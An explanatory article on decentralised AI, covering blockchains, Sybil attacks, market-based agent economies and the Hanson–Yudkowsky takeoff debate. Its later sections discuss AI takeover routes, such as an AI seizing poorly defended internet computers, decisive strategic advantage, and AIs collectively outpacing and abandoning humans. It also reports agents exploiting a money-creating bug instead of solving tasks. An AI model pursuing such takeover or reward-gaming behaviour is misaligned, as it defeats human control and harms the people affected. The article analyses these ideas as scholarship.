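# Decentralised AI, blockchain networks and the idea of a superintelligence spread across competing agents

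## What it means to spread AI across many agents, owners or machines

Decentralised AI is a loose name for proposals and predictions in which advanced artificial intelligence belongs to many agents, owners or machines instead of residing in one system under one controller. The idea goes back at least to 1988, when researchers described markets in which computer programs would buy and sell work from one another. Later versions include blockchain networks that pay strangers for AI work, and the hypothesis that general intelligence will first emerge from a network of specialised agents. (An agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own, such as running code or placing an order.)

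Interest in the subject comes mostly from the prospect of superintelligence, meaning an AI system or collection of systems far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. Some people fear that whoever controlled a single superintelligent system would control everything else, and see many competing systems as the remedy. Others think competing systems would create their own dangers. People on both sides use the word "decentralised" for different arrangements.

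### Hardware, ownership, power and capability

A project can spread out at least four things, and much of the confusion about decentralised AI seems to come from running them together:

- Computing hardware. The machines that train and run the models may stand in one building or in thousands of homes and data centres.
- Ownership. One company may own the machines, the models and the income, or many people may each own a piece.
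- Decision-making power. Some group can change the rules, direct the work or switch the system off, and that group may be large or tiny.
- Capability. One model may be able to do nearly everything, or many narrower systems may manage it only by working together.

The nearest precedent is a 2017 essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, which the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) republished. Buterin asks how many physical computers make up a system, how many people or organisations ultimately control them, and whether the system's interface and data look like a single object or a swarm. He regards the answers as largely independent. For AI, control is worth splitting further into owning the machines and deciding what they do, because different people often do each.

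A company might run ten thousand copies of one model as agents, each on a different customer's task. The hardware may span several continents, but the company owns all of it and can change or stop every copy. The agents do not divide the capability among themselves either, since each can do whatever the others can.

Bittensor, a blockchain market that pays for AI work, is nearly the opposite. Independent operators supply the machines, but in mid-2026 all privileged changes to the network went through three keys belonging to one foundation, according to Bittensor's *Governance*. A planned system that would give more participants a vote had not reached the main network as of June 2026, according to Bittensor's *Governance Plan*.

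Bitcoin falls somewhere in between. A common measure of concentration is the Nakamoto coefficient, the number of parties that would have to collude to gain significant control of a network. Asianet Newsable's *ARK, Glassnode Rank Bitcoin Most Decentralized*, a news report on a joint study by the investment firm ARK Invest and the data firm Glassnode, puts Bitcoin's figure at three, because three mining pools together direct more than 51% of the network's computing power. A mining pool is a group of machine owners who combine their computing and split the reward. The pools do not necessarily own the machines, and owners can withdraw the pools' control by moving their computing elsewhere. Solana, a rival network, scores 19 and so looks far less concentrated, but nearly all of its machines sit in data centres, compared with only 16% of Bitcoin's.

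When a firm publishes a model for anyone to download, thousands of people can own a copy, run it on their own hardware and direct it as they like. But each copy has the model's full capability, and that single firm did the training.

Projects may advertise how many machines they have because machines are easy to count. Arguments that decentralisation would prevent an abuse of power depend on who makes the decisions, which is much harder to determine.

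### Singletons, multipolar worlds and takeoff

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Many advocates of decentralisation want to avoid this outcome. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop.

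Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton can contain a wide variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, so a large population of AI agents is little evidence of whether a singleton exists. If all sufficiently advanced individuals came to accept fundamentally the same values, those values and the individuals who held them would also together form an agency in his sense. By that standard, thousands of separately owned AI systems could amount to a singleton without anybody having planned it, if their shared goals led them to act as one.

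In a multipolar world, by contrast, several or many powerful AIs or AI owners coexist. The term comes from international relations, where scholars call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on whether it has one, two or more than two centres of power (EA Forum glossary entry, 2021). According to the same entry, writers sometimes use "multipolar" for any world that is not unipolar, including one with two powers.

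Those terms describe outcomes, while takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In a local takeoff, one project pulls far ahead of the others. In a distributed takeoff, many projects, firms or agents share the progress. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), a survey by Matthew Barnett, traces the local view to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a single intelligence to outstrip the world's ability to control it, probably by repeatedly improving itself. The economist Robin Hanson replied that AI capability was unlikely to grow so unevenly between projects.

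Locality and speed are separate, though people often merge them. Hanson, for example, thought AI might double the world economy in months, which would be fast. Bostrom later classified takeoffs by duration alone: slow ones last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes, hours or days. Locality and speed do interact, since a very fast takeoff leaves the rest of the world little time to catch up with a leader. But a distributed takeoff could be quick, and it could still end in a singleton if one participant later beat or absorbed the others. A reader replying to Barnett's survey also distinguishes systems that advance side by side without competing, at least for a while, from systems that actively compete, and finds the competitive case more worrying.

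### How a blockchain keeps a shared record

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep, using a fixed rule to agree on its contents. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes how blockchains work.

1. Ana's software writes the payment down as a transaction and signs it with her private key, a secret number. A matching public key lets anyone check the signature without learning the secret.
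2. The software sends the transaction to some of the network's computers, called nodes, which pass it on to the others. It then waits in a queue.
3. One node gathers waiting transactions into a block and publishes it. The block includes a hash of the previous block's header. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from a piece of data, and changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different one.
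4. The other nodes check every transaction and reject the block if any of them is invalid. If two nodes publish rival blocks at about the same time, most networks keep whichever chain grows longer.

Altering an old block changes its fingerprint, which breaks the link to every later block, and the other nodes can see the break. Yaga and colleagues call such records "tamper evident and tamper resistant" rather than "immutable", the term people often use, partly because a party with more than half of the resources used to produce blocks can add them faster than everyone else and replace recent blocks with its own version.

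The fixed rule also has to determine who publishes the next block. Bitcoin uses proof of work, a race to solve a puzzle by trial and error. Yaga and colleagues had a computer search for a number that, when appended to the word "blockchain", gave a hash starting with six zeros. It took 10,730,896 guesses, or 54 seconds on old hardware. Each extra zero makes the search sixteen times longer on average, but checking an answer always takes a single hash.

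Other networks use proof of stake, which requires tokens. A token is a tradable unit recorded on the blockchain. In the AI networks, people use tokens to pay for work and to vote. Stake is tokens that a holder locks up, and generally cannot spend in the meantime, to gain voting weight or earn rewards. In the simplest version of proof of stake, the network picks publishers at random in proportion to their stake, so a holder with 42% of the stake publishes about 42% of the blocks.

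Some blockchains can also hold smart contracts, which are programs that the chain stores and its nodes run. A smart contract can release money automatically when its conditions are met. If Ana put her payment into one, Ben would not have to trust her or a bank to hand it over, though he would have to trust that the program had no bugs.

People still govern blockchains. Yaga and colleagues call it a misconception that no one controls a blockchain, since software developers, block publishers and ordinary users each hold some control. In 2013 a faulty release of the main Bitcoin program split the record into two competing chains, and the developers chose which one to abandon. People also have to maintain the cryptography. *Nine Bitcoin Developers Make Post-Quantum Signatures Top Priority* (Coin Insider, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, nine developers gave top priority to signatures that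 quantum computers cannot forge, though they knew of no concrete attack. The US National Security Agency had earlier urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to such signatures.

### One party posing as many

Many of these networks are permissionless, meaning anyone can join without approval. This exposes them to Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 Microsoft Research paper on networks that protect themselves by redundancy. For example, a network might give the same job to ten machines and accept the majority's answer, but an attacker who secretly runs seven of them can decide that answer.

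Douceur proved that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, a network can limit this attack only under conditions that large networks cannot meet in practice. The available defence is to make each identity pass a test that uses up resources, such as solving a puzzle. But the weakest honest member must be able to pass the test, so an attacker with ρ times that member's resources can present ρ identities. If the network does not test everyone at the same time, even that limit disappears, because the attacker can use the same machine for one test after another.

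Letting members vouch for newcomers does not stop one attacker from gaining many identities. Suppose a network of 1,000 honest members admits anyone whom 50 of them have tested, and the members do not coordinate when they test. An attacker with minimal resources can then approach 20 separate groups of 50 in turn, using a different name each time, and gain 20 identities.

Proof of work and proof of stake avoid the problem by counting computing power or locked tokens instead of identities. A holder who splits 42% of the stake among a thousand accounts still has 42%. However, this defence gives wealthier participants more influence. An open network with no registrar cannot easily offer one vote per person, because it has no way to count the people using it.

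### What the record cannot check

The nodes can confirm that Ana signed a payment, that she had the money and that Ben's account received it, but not facts outside the record. Engineers call this limitation the oracle problem. Yaga and colleagues give the example of someone who buys a physical item with cryptocurrency, where nothing in the network shows whether the item shipped.

The same gap exists when someone buys AI work. If Ana pays Ben's machine to translate a contract, the chain can store a fingerprint of the translation so nobody can later swap in a different one. But the nodes have no rule for deciding whether the translation is accurate.

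Smart contracts are little help in running a large neural network. Every node that runs the contract must reach the same result, the contract can use only the data that someone passes in, and on open networks the user pays for the computation, up to a fixed limit. Many machines would have to repeat the same expensive calculation, so designers tend to run the AI elsewhere and report the result to the chain.

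Some work avoids the difficulty because it is hard to do but easy to check, such as solving a proof-of-work puzzle or writing a mathematical proof for a computer to verify. Judging a translation or a piece of legal advice can take about as much skill as producing it, so somebody has to score it, and the chain records the scores whether or not they are right. Choosing the scorers brings back the Sybil problem, since anyone who earns tokens from high scores has a motive to pose as several independent judges.

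### What a price tells a buyer, and what it leaves out

Many of the proposals rely on an agent economy, a market in which AI agents buy, sell and delegate work to one another. The case for coordinating agents through a market instead of a central planner draws heavily on *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Hayek (1945). Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is always scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, and that a planner could not collect it in time to use it.

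Hayek used tin as an example. Suppose that a new use for tin appears somewhere, or that a source of supply fails. The price rises, and tin users everywhere economise and turn to substitutes, which pushes up the prices of those as well. Almost none of them know why the price of tin rose, and the reason does not matter to them. Hayek compared the price system to "a system of telecommunications" that lets each producer watch a few pointers instead of the whole economy.

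This works well for tin, because buyers can tell what they are getting. A buyer who cannot tell a good translation from a bad one has reason to pick the cheapest, and the price is then a poor guide to quality. A market of AI agents therefore has the same problem of checking quality, whether or not it uses a blockchain.

Prices can also mislead when everyone knows exactly what they are buying, because prices do not reflect externalities, the effects of an activity on people who had no part in it. *Externalities*, an International Monetary Fund explainer (Helbling, 2017), gives pollution as a harmful example and research that adds to general knowledge as a beneficial one.

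A coordination failure happens when each party acts sensibly on its own but everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. For example, two workers who share the pay for a joint product may both slack off because each expects the other to. In an article for a World Bank conference in 2000, the economist Karla Hoff used the term more strictly, for cases where the better outcome would also be stable once everyone had reached it. An arms race may not meet that condition.

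Bostrom thought a singleton could solve problems that a world of many independent powers perhaps could not, and he listed arms races first. He said the ability to solve global coordination problems is the one property that all singletons share. The main drawback he named is that a singleton that goes bad has no rivals or neighbours. When one state among many adopts ruinous policies, its rivals can overtake it, its people can leave, and better-run neighbours offer a model for reform.

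## Intelligence built from competing programs, 1988 to 2026

Hayek's essay was about people, but from the 1980s computer scientists applied it to software, drawn by its account of knowledge. Somebody always plans, Hayek wrote, and the dispute is over whether one authority does it for everyone or many people do it separately. He allowed that a panel of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but they would still not know which cargo ship is about to sail half empty or which machine is standing idle. Officials cannot gather such facts as statistics either, because compiling statistics means lumping together things whose differences may matter to the decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make the decision, using prices to learn about the rest of the economy.

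### Programs that pay rent

In 1988 Mark Miller, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Eric Drexler, then at MIT, proposed running computers as markets. An operating system is a kind of central planner that shares out processor time and memory among programs by general rules. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, expected such rules to become grossly inefficient in large networks of dissimilar machines, because knowledge of what the programs need is spread among thousands of programmers. They called their alternative "agoric", from the Greek word for a marketplace.

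In an agoric system, whoever owns a machine charges programs for using it. The programs pass the cost on to the programs or people they serve, and can add a royalty for their author. A program that repeatedly receives requests for the same result can either store it or recompute it each time. Storing it is cheaper when the memory's rent over a given period is less than the cost of recomputing the result for every request in that period. If the price of memory goes up, programs across the system will discard their least valuable stored results without any central instruction.

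In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller (1988) described how trading among programs might start. Programs would buy processor time at auction, with bids that could rise automatically until they succeeded. A program that needed another to stay in memory would pay it a retainer, and the system would evict any program that could not pay its rent.

A market of programs depends on secure ownership. Many operating systems give each running process an equal turn on the processor, so a program can enlarge its share by splitting into more processes, much as a Sybil attacker gains votes by inventing identities. A program that has to buy its turns gains nothing by splitting. Miller and Drexler saw that blacklists similarly fail where new names are easy to get, so they expected markets to rely on good reputations, which a newcomer could begin to earn by posting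 a bond.

Miller and Drexler did not want markets everywhere, because the overhead of accounting and negotiation would outweigh any gain for small enough programs. Economists explain the existence of firms in a similar way. Miller and Drexler predicted "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

Their most ambitious claim concerned AI. They wrote that human society as a whole is arguably the most intelligent system known, if intelligence means the range of goals a system can achieve and how quickly and efficiently it does so. Society manages this without having goals of its own, and a large market of programs might too. But they had no working system. Their evidence was that laboratory auctions among people with very little information quickly reached efficient prices, and that simple trading programs had done about as well. They thought agoric systems did not yet exist mainly because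 programmers could still manage their software without markets.

### The Hayek machine

Dividing the reward when many programs contribute to one success is a harder problem than renting out processor time. Miller and Drexler quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who had asked in 1961 whether each of a million decisions in a game of chess should get a millionth of the credit. Miller and Drexler expected programs to bargain over the shares.

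Eric Baum, of the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, let an auction set the shares instead, in a system he called the Hayek machine. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), he explained that the market price of using an agent comes to estimate the reward that will follow, and that the agent with the highest estimate acts next. Baum and Durdanovic described a more developed version in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000).

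An agent in that version is a short computer program with an account of money. At each step, every agent simulates its moves on the current state of a puzzle and estimates the value of the resulting state. It bids that estimate, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction and makes its moves. It then collects any reward from the puzzle, plus the next winner's bid. An agent that makes progress can therefore profit long before any agent solves the puzzle, because a later agent will pay more for the improved position.

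An agent that grows rich enough creates a mutated copy of itself, gives it starting capital and takes a share of its profits. Each agent also pays a small tax on the computation it uses. If an agent's wealth falls below its starting capital, the system removes it and returns its remaining wealth to its creator.

Baum and Durdanovic based these rules on the requirements that everything has an owner, that trades are voluntary and that money is conserved, so whatever one agent pays, another receives. The winner of an auction owns the whole puzzle until another agent buys it. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. If agents trade only at a profit, a newcomer can make money only by increasing the total that the economy earns from the outside world.

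They tested the machine mostly on a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The first stack is a template that the player cannot touch, and the other three hold the same blocks in disorder. The player moves one block at a time until the second stack matches the template, then declares the puzzle finished. The player earns a reward only if the copy is correct.

The best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with templates 200 blocks high, after about a week of training on one desktop computer. Hundreds of agents acted in turn on each puzzle. In Baum and Durdanovic's own comparisons, a neural network never got beyond eight blocks, and genetic programming, which evolves single programs instead of an economy of them, reached about four. The agents divided up the work without anyone assigning roles. A few cleared wrong blocks off the second stack, about a thousand tried different ways of adding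 right ones, and others declared the puzzle finished.

The 200-block figure depended on a function, supplied by Baum and Durdanovic, that counts how many blocks, from the bottom up, are already correct. Most agents based their bids on it, and without it the machine reached about 50 blocks. A change to the programming language let the machine discover the exact function, but that version ran so slowly that it had reached only 20 blocks after a week. Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, had reported an earlier version that could solve block puzzles of any size, but only with rewards for partial progress.

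Baum and Durdanovic's most informative runs are probably those in which they broke their own rules. When new agents arrived with money from outside, or a bug created money, the machine learned to exploit that source and the agents stopped cooperating on the puzzles. When the tax drained money too fast, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents. They also tried choosing winners by lottery, with better odds for higher bids, so an owner could no longer refuse to sell. Those runs never got past six blocks, even with the counting function.

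The machine did less well on other problems. It learned to solve about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube and then stopped improving, because the next useful sequence of moves was too long for random mutation to find. In Rush Hour, a commercial game about moving cars out of a traffic jam, it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles across all runs and at most nine in any one run. Another version with a more powerful programming language found a general solution to the block puzzles but also got stuck on the cube. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* later reimplemented that version. The auction could divide credit among hundreds of agents, but it depended on mutation to produce useful ones.

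### Economy of Minds

Language models offer a better source of mutations, because they can rewrite an agent's instructions in response to what went wrong. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, kept most of Baum's economy but replaced the short programs with language-model agents. Each agent has a bid, an account and two written prompts. The model uses the trigger prompt to decide whether the agent should act in the current situation, and the action prompt contains the instructions for acting. All the agents run on the same model, which does not change during the experiment.

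1. Every agent checks its trigger against the current state of the task. Those whose answer is yes can take part in the auction.
2. The eligible agent with the highest bid wins and acts.
3. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner. The first winner pays "the house", which is outside the economy.
4. The winner keeps any reward that its action earns. If the reward comes only at the end, the last agent to act receives it.
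5. From time to time every agent pays rent, so an agent that never acts runs out of money. The system removes agents that go bankrupt.
6. The language model writes new agents, either by varying the prompts of a rich agent (exploitation) or by amending those of a failed one (exploration).

If W is an agent's wealth, b the winner's bid and r the reward for the step, the accounts change like this:

W(winner) ← W(winner) − b + r

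W(previous winner) ← W(previous winner) + b

Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 3 and a verifier bids 4, they act in that order, and a correct answer pays 10. The planner pays 2 to the house and receives 3 from the executor, so it gains 1. The executor pays 3 and receives 4, so it also gains 1. The verifier pays 4 and collects the reward of 10, so it gains 6. The gains add up to 8, which is the reward minus the planner's payment to the house.

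If the answer is wrong, the planner and the executor still gain 1 each, because the agents after them have already paid, but the verifier loses 4. The loss moves back to the earlier agents only when the verifier goes bankrupt. The system then removes the verifier, resets the remaining agents' accounts to their balances before the task, and runs the task again. The table shows a series of failures in which each agent starts with 9. It leaves out rent and replacement agents.

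| After failed task | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | bankrupt |
| 4 | 13 | 5 | – |
| 5 | 14 | 2 | – |
| 6 | 12 | bankrupt | – |

On the rerun of the third task the executor acts last, so nobody pays it and it loses 3. The same thing happens to the planner after the sixth task, and from then on it loses 2 every time.

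If the planner's bad plans caused all of these failures, the planner earned money from them for some time while two possibly competent agents went bankrupt. A better verifier could have protected itself by declining to act on a hopeless plan. It could do this only through its trigger, because its bid stays the same however good or bad the plan looks.

A new agent's bid is permanently fixed at slightly more than the highest bid it first competes against, so it wins its first auction and gets at least one trial. If no other agent is eligible at that step, its bid is barely above zero. In the example, a replacement verifier might then pay the executor almost nothing for work that cost the executor 3, even when the answer is right. Bids would recover only as later newcomers outbid one another.

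Agents in the Hayek machine, by contrast, calculated a new bid for every state of the puzzle. Qi and colleagues cite Hayek, who thought that prices work less well as they become more rigid, but they found that fixed bids worked better than bids set by the language model or bids proportional to wealth. Baum had found that adjustable bids can cause speculative bubbles.

Qi and colleagues prove that fixed bids can still approximate value, assuming that payoffs stay stable and that the language model always has some chance of writing a near-ideal agent. Agents that bid more than their actions bring in go bankrupt, while those that bid less do well and are then outbid by their descendants. In a recurring situation, the highest surviving bid therefore ends up just below what the best possible agent's action would be worth.

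Colluding agents are harder to remove. Payments between them cancel out, so bankruptcy is certain to eliminate them only if every possible group of survivors loses money in its dealings with everyone else. A cartel that breaks even can persist or become a monopoly.

Baum's agents funded their own offspring, whereas the published procedure for Economy of Minds gives new agents starting wealth and does not specify a deduction from the parent's. Money from outside the system ruined the Hayek machine. Rent and bankruptcies may remove enough money from Economy of Minds to prevent the same failure, but Qi and colleagues do not test whether they do.

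### Results on five tasks

Most of the experiments compare a market of restricted agents with unrestricted agents. On the finance task, for example, each agent in the market can use only one of four tools, while the unrestricted agent can use all four.

| Task | Market | One unrestricted agent | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH), % correct | mean 43.9, best 57.0 | 51.9 | – |
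| Financial research, % correct | mean 52.5, best 65.0 | 45.0 | debate 50.0, GEA 50.0 |
| Scientific research, % correct | mean 8.5, best 20.0 | – | GEA mean 1.8, best 5.0 |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 | DOSA 80.2 |
| Moving data between clouds, cost in dollars (lower is better) | mean 673, best 657 | 930 | repeated attempts 999 |

In the debate method, restricted agents discuss the problem without a market. GEA is a group of unrestricted agents that improve by sharing experience, and DOSA is a specialised search method that uses no language model. The single agent on the cloud task is OpenEvolve, which improves a program step by step. "Repeated attempts" means the best result from many tries by a team of agents with no market.

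On MATH, Qi and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a deliberately weak model, and limited each agent in the market to 64 to 256 language-model tokens (fragments of words, unrelated to blockchain tokens), too few to work through a whole problem. Their main results table gives 57.0% for the trained market and 51.9% for a single unrestricted agent, and they write that the market exceeds the baseline. They label 57.0% as the best run only later, in a table of ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one part of a system. That table gives the same market a mean of 43.9%, eight points below the single agent. The 51.9% is also a published score for the model, not a result from their own run.

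The mean may understate what the trained market can do. Qi and colleagues do not specify what the MATH mean averages over, but on the science task the mean covers versions of the market saved during training. If the MATH mean does too, it includes partly trained markets. Even so, a comparison between the best of several results and a single published score is weak evidence that the market was better. With a second model, Gemma 2 9B, the reported lead was under one point, 45.1% to 44.3%. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from the Harvard institute where some of the researchers work, repeats the comparison between 57% and 51.9% without giving the mean.

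The finance and science tests have only 20 questions each, so one question is worth five points. The market's mean score on finance is half a question higher than the debate method's.

The cloud task is more convincing. The market's solutions cost 28% less on average over three attempts than the single agent's, and the market used 30 rounds of improvement compared with the single agent's 300. On chip design, the market repeatedly settled on an efficient arrangement that engineers already knew, without being given it as a template. It beat DOSA by a wide margin, but a single agent on the same model came within about 10% of the market's result.

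None of these comparisons holds computing power equal. Each trigger check calls the language model, so a market of 14 agents makes dozens of calls to finish a task in three steps. According to John, the researchers plan to compare the market, on the same budget, with a stronger model and with a single model that gets more computation per problem.

### Which parts of the market matter

In ablations on the finance task, removing the auction lowered the mean from 52.5% to 48.0%, a drop of less than one question. Without amended versions of failed agents the mean fell to 26.0%, and without variations on rich agents it fell to 33.5%. These results suggest that the auction matters less than the creation of new agents. Much of the gain seems to come from the language model rewriting prompts, with the accounts determining which prompts it rewrites. On MATH, raising the rent, raising the rewards and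 lowering the rewards each lowered the mean by two to five points.

In the science runs, the executor began with four general instructions. After five generations of rewriting it had eight, including ones to count its equations against its unknowns and to substitute its answer back into the original problem. The market concentrated ability in this executor's descendants, which handled nine of the eleven successful tasks. An early success took ten steps and used all five roles. A later one took three steps, and the verifiers did not take part because the executor was already doing their checks.

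Qi and colleagues also tested whether a generalist would take over. They added an agent with all four tools to the finance market. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single copy, while the specialists grew in number. They explain that the generalist's prompt filled up with general cautions while the specialists' prompts became more precise. But the generalist ran on the same model as the other agents, so the test does not show what would happen if a much more capable model joined the market.

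### How decentralised the system is

The hardware, ownership and rules are all centralised. One research group ran the experiments, and the models it hosted itself needed at most one graphics processor per experiment. The researchers chose the starting roles, the rent, the size of the rewards and the limits on population. On the science task they also barred the same role from acting twice in a row. One program runs the auctions and ranks all the accounts to find the richest and poorest agents. The system does decentralise the choice of who acts next, since no agent hands out the work.

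The agents' abilities are less dispersed than they seem. Hayek's case for markets rests on people knowing different things, but these agents all use the same model, and the researchers created most of the differences between them by limiting their tools or the length of their answers. The agents do see different search results and accumulate different lessons in their prompts, so they have a modest version of the dispersed knowledge Hayek described. The experiments are stronger evidence that a market can recombine an ability researchers have divided among agents than that it can pool knowledge no participant could have had alone.

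The reward also comes from outside the agents. On the MATH benchmark it depends on the known answer, and on the chip and cloud tasks a simulator computes the score. Agents that buy from and sell to each other would have to judge the work themselves, and a network that pays strangers in tokens would need trustworthy judges.

Judging can also be expensive. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes a market for news research in which cheap agents learn how to bid instead of keeping fixed bids. The market closed 82% of the accuracy gap between a single cheap agent and a stronger model. The agents cost about a twentieth as much as the stronger model, but the market also needs an assessor, which nearly doubled the total cost to about a tenth of the stronger model's.

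## The debate over a single winner or a shared takeoff, 2008 to 2026

The agents in Baum's economy could trade, reproduce and go bankrupt, but none could redesign itself. In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about what would happen if an AI could redesign itself. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, while Hanson expected something closer to the industrial revolution, with many parties sharing the gains. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is slang for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities.

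### The company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary firm called UberTool. Toolmakers use tools themselves, so tools can improve in a cycle, with A helping to improve B, B helping C and C helping A. UberTool plans to drive such a cycle as hard as it can, keeping its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

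Hanson then gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a San Francisco audience its first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could pull ahead of everyone else by using its tools to build better tools, this one had as good a chance as any. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed some key idea. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

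Yudkowsky thought the crucial difference between an AI and Engelbart's team was that an AI that rewrites its own design improves the thing that does the designing. Better tools helped the engineers but did not change their brains. He called the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work "recursivity", and thought it was a large part of why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

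Suppose each improvement makes possible k further improvements of the same size. If k is 0.5, the first improvement leads to one more in total before the process dies out, and if k is 0.9, it leads to nine more. If k is above 1, the process continues until an outside resource runs short. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to fizzle or to explode, because a smooth path between the two would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

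Yudkowsky later supported this argument with the example of computer chips. Engineers had been doubling transistor density about every 18 months. He asked whether it would still take 18 months if the engineers were minds running a million times faster, which could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which summarises this and a later debate, accepts that the doubling would come sooner but adds that other inputs would then limit the speed of progress.

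Compounding gains produce a single winner only if rivals cannot get hold of them. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart shared the mouse because his fellow scientists had much the same goals. AI projects with different values, each hoping to be first to an enormous prize, would have less reason to share, he argued. An AI might also seize the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson replied that he did not see why an AI would have more cumulative advantage than a human team building tools.

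### What lets one competitor pull away

The most useful part of the exchange may be Hanson's list of what determines how far the best competitor in any field gets ahead of the rest. The gap widens if early wins make later wins easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if competitors can see and copy each other's work, if they use common standards, or if they buy inputs from one another, since a winner's gains then go partly to its suppliers.

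Hanson found examples of both outcomes in history. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated all others. Farming and industry spread far more evenly, mainly, he argued, because information had come to leak more easily. He took this as a good sign for the next transition.

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own, including recursivity, so he and Hanson disagreed mainly about the size of each effect. Hanson also thought that an AI's power would come mostly from a large stock of knowledge, which AIs could share or sell, and only slightly from clever design. He forecast that the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains, which now looks unlikely, but the argument about leaks does not depend on that forecast.

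### How large a lead would be decisive

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for a project to take complete control of the world. A project with this advantage could then create the singleton he had defined in 2005.

Bostrom compared the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff. A leader six months ahead in a takeoff that lasts a week finishes before the runner-up has begun. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the runner-up goes through nearly all of it alongside the leader. A faster takeoff is therefore more likely to end with one winner rather than several, though a takeoff of months or a few years could go either way.

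Those who have such an advantage may also choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to rule the world, but nobody can be sure that an AI, or whoever controlled one, would show the same restraint.

### A takeoff by a whole community

In Bostrom's account, the runner-up is another project much like the leader. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* considered a different possibility, in which no single AI gets far ahead but AIs as a group leave humans behind. It started from an argument by the writer Magnus Vinding. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, most of it lies outside any one person's head, in language, tools and other people's work. Thirty humans alone in the wild would have about as little power over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees. To defeat human society, an AI would therefore have to match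 the whole society, not just a single human, and for a long time its easiest route to power would be to trade with that society.

J Storrs Hall had argued on economic grounds that an AI improving its own software does better to specialise in what it does best and buy the rest, because everyone else is improving their software too. This is also Hanson's position, but Hall did not find it reassuring, because AIs that think faster than people can also talk to each other faster. He sketched an AI economy that grows from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in ten years, doubling roughly every seven months.

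Sotala concluded that a community of AIs might begin by trading with humans and later take off together, and that from outside this might look no different from a single AI taking off. The AIs would eventually stop trading with humans because humans would be too slow. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human could hire another such mind and wait what feels like an hour, or hire a person and wait what feels like six weeks.

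Vinding's defence against this was tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that keeps an economy running, such as how to work the valves on an oil rig or read faces. Sotala answered that tacit knowledge is mostly pattern recognition, which machines were already learning quickly, and that firms would rebuild their operations to give AI the data it needed. The time that physical work takes is a better defence. A reader replying to Sotala argued that manufacturing and transport are too slow for a takeoff in minutes or days, and that a takeoff might take decades if progress depends heavily on physical experiments.

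### Gradual takeoff

By 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano had taken over from Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress. He made a testable prediction that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that if somebody can build a remarkable machine this year, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and it would already have been valuable.

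Yudkowsky replied with the example of chimpanzees and humans. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons in the brain grew about fourfold between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with no dramatic result, and about fourfold again between chimpanzees and humans, who went on to build nuclear power stations. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, so it could leave easy gains untouched for millions of years. AI companies, he said, are constantly looking for useful abilities and would not miss such gains.

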